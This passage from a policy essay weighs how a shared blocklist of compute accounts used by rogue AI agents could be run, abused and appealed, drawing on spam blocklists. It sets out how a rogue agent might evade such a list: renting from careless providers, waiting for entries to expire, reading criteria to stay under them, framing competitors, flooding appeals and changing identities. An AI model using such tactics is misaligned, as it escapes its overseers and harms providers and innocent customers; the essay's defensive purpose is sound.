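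Compute providers have more incentive than mail operators to question a blocklist entry, because they lose income when a customer is wrongly listed, whereas a mail operator has no relationship with the sender. This gives a provider good reason to question entries for large accounts, but much less reason to spend an hour investigating an applicant worth $20 a month.

### Four ways to run it

Spamhaus can act quickly partly because it owns much of its evidence, such as the mail its spamtraps collect, and needs nobody's permission to read it. An independent non-profit listing compute accounts would have little evidence of its own apart from planted credentials, so it would depend on providers and AI developers for the rest. It would also need money. Receivers pay for Spamhaus' data because it saves them money, but a compute list would save providers rather little. AI developers might pay instead,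 and the largest contributor could then gain influence over the list.

Part of the system needed to run such a list may already be in development. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents, and no single company or part of the industry would control its findings, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Members would report cases in which an AI system accessed someone else's systems without permission, and keep records of the identities and credentials involved, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control.

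Turning SAFE into a blocklist would be risky. Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible but would have four business days to send SAFE a first report, which is much too slow for stopping an agent. SAFE also copies NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which exists to help people learn from accidents. It offers no formal legal protection to companies that report, so they might fear lawsuits and report less if their reports started getting customers cut off.

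Kelly and Saade propose a body owned by the providers to deal with attackers' use of cloud servers in general. It would be a non-profit trade association that starts with American providers and later admits reputable foreign ones and security companies. Its members already hold the account data, and Kelly and Saade recommend federated learning to avoid pooling it. Each provider trains a copy of a shared detection model on its own customers' records and sends only the changes in the model's internal numbers to a central server, which combines them and returns an improved model to everyone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report from Australia's industry department, describes a related approach in a 2025 trial, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

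Federated learning could help a provider notice a suspicious account, but it can't replace a list, because the provider still wouldn't know that a new applicant is a customer a competitor has just expelled. The provider may also be unable to find out why the system flagged somebody, a problem Kelly and Saade acknowledge.

The main weakness of provider ownership is that providers compete with each other. A large provider could benefit from listing a small reseller's customers, or from demanding checks that only large companies can afford. Competitors who agree on whom to refuse may also violate antitrust law. A 2015 American law protected companies that shared threat information from some liability and antitrust claims, but the Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) reported that it had lapsed. In any case, protection for sharing information does not permit companies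 to refuse a customer jointly.

Kelly and Saade prefer a consortium to compulsory identity checks, which isn't surprising, since Microsoft partly funded their work and most of their working group came from providers. Their reasons are still fairly good. They point out that attackers can hire an American to open the account, and that a check at sign-up doesn't cover what happens later. They have less evidence that a consortium would do better. Dutch ISPs and their government paid for AbuseHub, a clearing house that tells ISPs which customers have infected computers. Van Eeten's team found no compelling evidence that it directly reduced infections, although Dutch ISPs improved substantially over the same period.

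Only a government can force an unwilling provider to take part. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international regulator make large providers verify their biggest customers, check them against global watchlists and report suspicious activity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also recommends that providers keep records for policymakers, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules. A rogue agent might rent too little computing to reach a threshold meant for companies training large models, so a regulator would need different rules for rogue agents.

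A government agency could demand account data, and people could challenge its decisions in court. But formal decisions take time, and an agent can rent compute abroad in the meantime. Kelly and Saade advise against making government agencies even standing members of a consortium. They worry that customers would see the consortium as a surveillance programme, and that American courts might treat the providers as agents of the government, which would make them subject to constitutional limits on searches.

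With several competing lists, a wrongly listed customer could go to a provider that uses a different one, and a careless list operator would lose users. Post admired this arrangement in the early blocklists. But a rogue agent could switch providers in the same way. Competing lists would also divide the evidence. One operator might have an agent's email address and another its payment card, and neither could connect the two.

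| Arrangement | Speed | Access to account data | Independence from rivals | Where a wrongly listed customer can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent non-profit | Fast once evidence arrives | Only what others hand over | Good, if no company dominates the funding | Providers that don't follow the list |
| Body owned by providers | Fast among members | Best | Poor | Non-members, often smaller |
| Public agency | Slow for formal decisions | Good, with legal powers | Good, but open to political pressure | Court, or a foreign provider |
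| Several competing lists | Varies | Split between lists | Varies | Providers that use another list |

The non-profit looks like the best choice, provided a limited legal duty supports it. Providers would keep their customers' records and submit only the identifying details of accounts they had investigated. The law would require every sizeable provider to answer a report within, say, a day, but the provider would decide what to do about the account. This arrangement wouldn't give anyone the power to stop an agent everywhere. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that no organisation currently has the standing to do that, and that operators who tried to act together might lack legal cover.

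### False reports and endless appeals

People already use automated complaints to get innocent customers cut off. In October 2024 somebody sent connection attempts that appeared to come from relays in Tor, a volunteer network that hides its users' locations. The security systems that received them flagged the relays for scanning for weaknesses and automatically sent complaints to the relays' hosts. A few relays went offline before defenders found the source and stopped it on 7 November, according to *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024). A message in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* (2024) shows that one relay operator received a suspension notice with no explanation.

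Judy (2024), in *abuse of abuse notices*, told other network operators that he had written about this trick in 2022 and had seen people selling it as a service on hacking forums. Another participant said that the company complaining about his Tor relay knew its notices were wrong and intended to keep sending them.

An AI agent could do this very cheaply. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a system on three blockchains where anyone can rate AI agents. The median cost of inventing or destroying an agent's reputation was under six cents on the most expensive of the three. Depending on the blockchain, 59% to 91% of reviewers showed signs of being coordinated fakes.

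A list operator therefore can't treat the number of reports as evidence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the rules governing registered agents could require them to report any unregistered agent they meet. Those reports would arrive quickly, but a thousand of them might come from one hostile agent. Banning a dishonest reporter doesn't help if it can return under another name, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) identifies this lack of lasting identity as a general weakness of reputation in markets for AI agents. So only companies and people with something to lose should be able to cause a listing, and they should have to supply logs. Anyone else's report could at most prompt an investigation.

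An agent can also frame somebody without reporting anything. It could open an account using a competitor's company name and phone number, attack a few websites and wait for the provider to report it. The provider's report would be honest, but the entry would name the competitor. Each entry should therefore separate details the provider verified from those the customer entered, and nobody should lose an account over unverified details.

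An agent could also abuse the appeals process by flooding it. Suppose a list operator has ten reviewers who can each handle 20 appeals a day, and an agent files 10,000 plausible ones overnight. That creates a 50-day backlog, and an honest company caught in it may go out of business while it waits. Charging a fee for appeals would bring back the bad incentives of paid delisting. It would be better to accept one appeal per listed account, through the provider that holds the account, and to let the customer go directly to the operator if the provider doesn't forward the appeal within a day.

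The appeal should depend mainly on whether an identifiable person accepts responsibility for the account and can show that they control it. An agent could pay someone to pretend, but that person would be answerable for what the agent did. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes agent IDs, which could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates. Honest operators might eventually use these IDs to support their appeals, but no widely trusted organisation issues them yet.

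### What to copy from the blocklists

Spamhaus publishes its definition of spam, so senders know what to avoid, and a compute list needs a published standard too. But a capable agent can read the criteria and stay just within what they allow. The operator could publish the standard and keep the detection thresholds secret. Honest customers would then see what they must prove, but outsiders couldn't check how the operator applied the standard.

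Entries should expire unless someone renews them. This works for the CSS because a spammer who starts again is quickly caught again. But an agent may wait for its entry to expire, and Kelly and Saade note that attackers' accounts can sit idle for long periods. How long an entry should last therefore depends on what it contains. A phone number should come off within weeks, because it may get a new owner. The address of a server that rogue copies report to should stay on for as long as they keep contacting it.

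A listed customer should be given reasons, which DatabaseUSA spent two years requesting from Spamhaus without success. But an agent that is told "your card matched an account we closed for hacking" learns exactly what to replace. The operator could give the customer the date, the type of harm and the kind of detail that matched, and show the full evidence only to a reviewer. An honest customer may struggle to answer such a vague accusation, so the reviewer would have to actively look for innocent explanations.

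That reviewer should not be the person who made the listing, and for long suspensions should not work for the list operator. Outside review may be harder to arrange for compute accounts than for the SBL, because the reviewer would need to see private customer data and hardly anyone has experience telling a rogue agent from a badly written program.

Spamhaus' separation between publishing and blocking could easily become a formality for a compute list. The provider that reports an account may also be the one that suspends it, and other providers may suspend matching accounts automatically. A publisher also cannot control what users do with its data. Spamhaus complains that some mail services misuse its blocklists to block outgoing mail. The list operator could forbid automatic suspension in its contract with each provider, but it would have to be willing to cut off a provider that broke the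 contract.

Finally, the operator should defend lawsuits from the first day. Spamhaus withdrew from the e360 case and spent five years dealing with the consequences. The operator of a compute list may find it harder to defend itself, because it might have to reveal its detection methods or providers' confidential data in court. American legal protection for blocking "objectionable" material may also not cover refusing to rent someone a server. The operator would need money for lawyers before it published its first entry, because several lawsuits at once can quickly strain a small organisation, as they did MAPS.

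### The best arguments on each side

The best argument for a list is that sharing takes much less work than finding an agent. Once one provider has caught an agent, others could use the result within minutes. Without a list, each has to discover it separately, while the agent earns money and starts more copies. It also makes sense to begin early, because it takes years to earn providers' trust and learn how to handle evidence and appeals. If the first confirmed rogue agent appears before any of this exists, providers will probably email each other lists of suspicious customers, or a government will issue an emergency order. Innocent customers would have fewer protections under either than under a list with published rules.

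The best argument against a shared list is that the people who stayed on it would mostly be those least able to get off it. Only careful providers would follow the list, so a capable agent would rent from careless ones or use stolen accounts. It could also change its name whenever it needed to, while an honest person has only one. Without a confirmed rogue agent to list, the operator would also be tempted to broaden its criteria, and governments, copyright owners and rival AI companies would propose criteria of their own.

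This objection is very strong against a list that providers use to suspend people automatically. It is much weaker against an exchange that covers only stolen credentials, servers that rogue copies report to, and accounts that an AI developer has traced in its own logs, if a match on any of these leads only to an extra check. Such an exchange would miss many agents, but a provider could follow it at little cost, and a mistaken match would usually delay an innocent customer by an hour rather than shut down their business.
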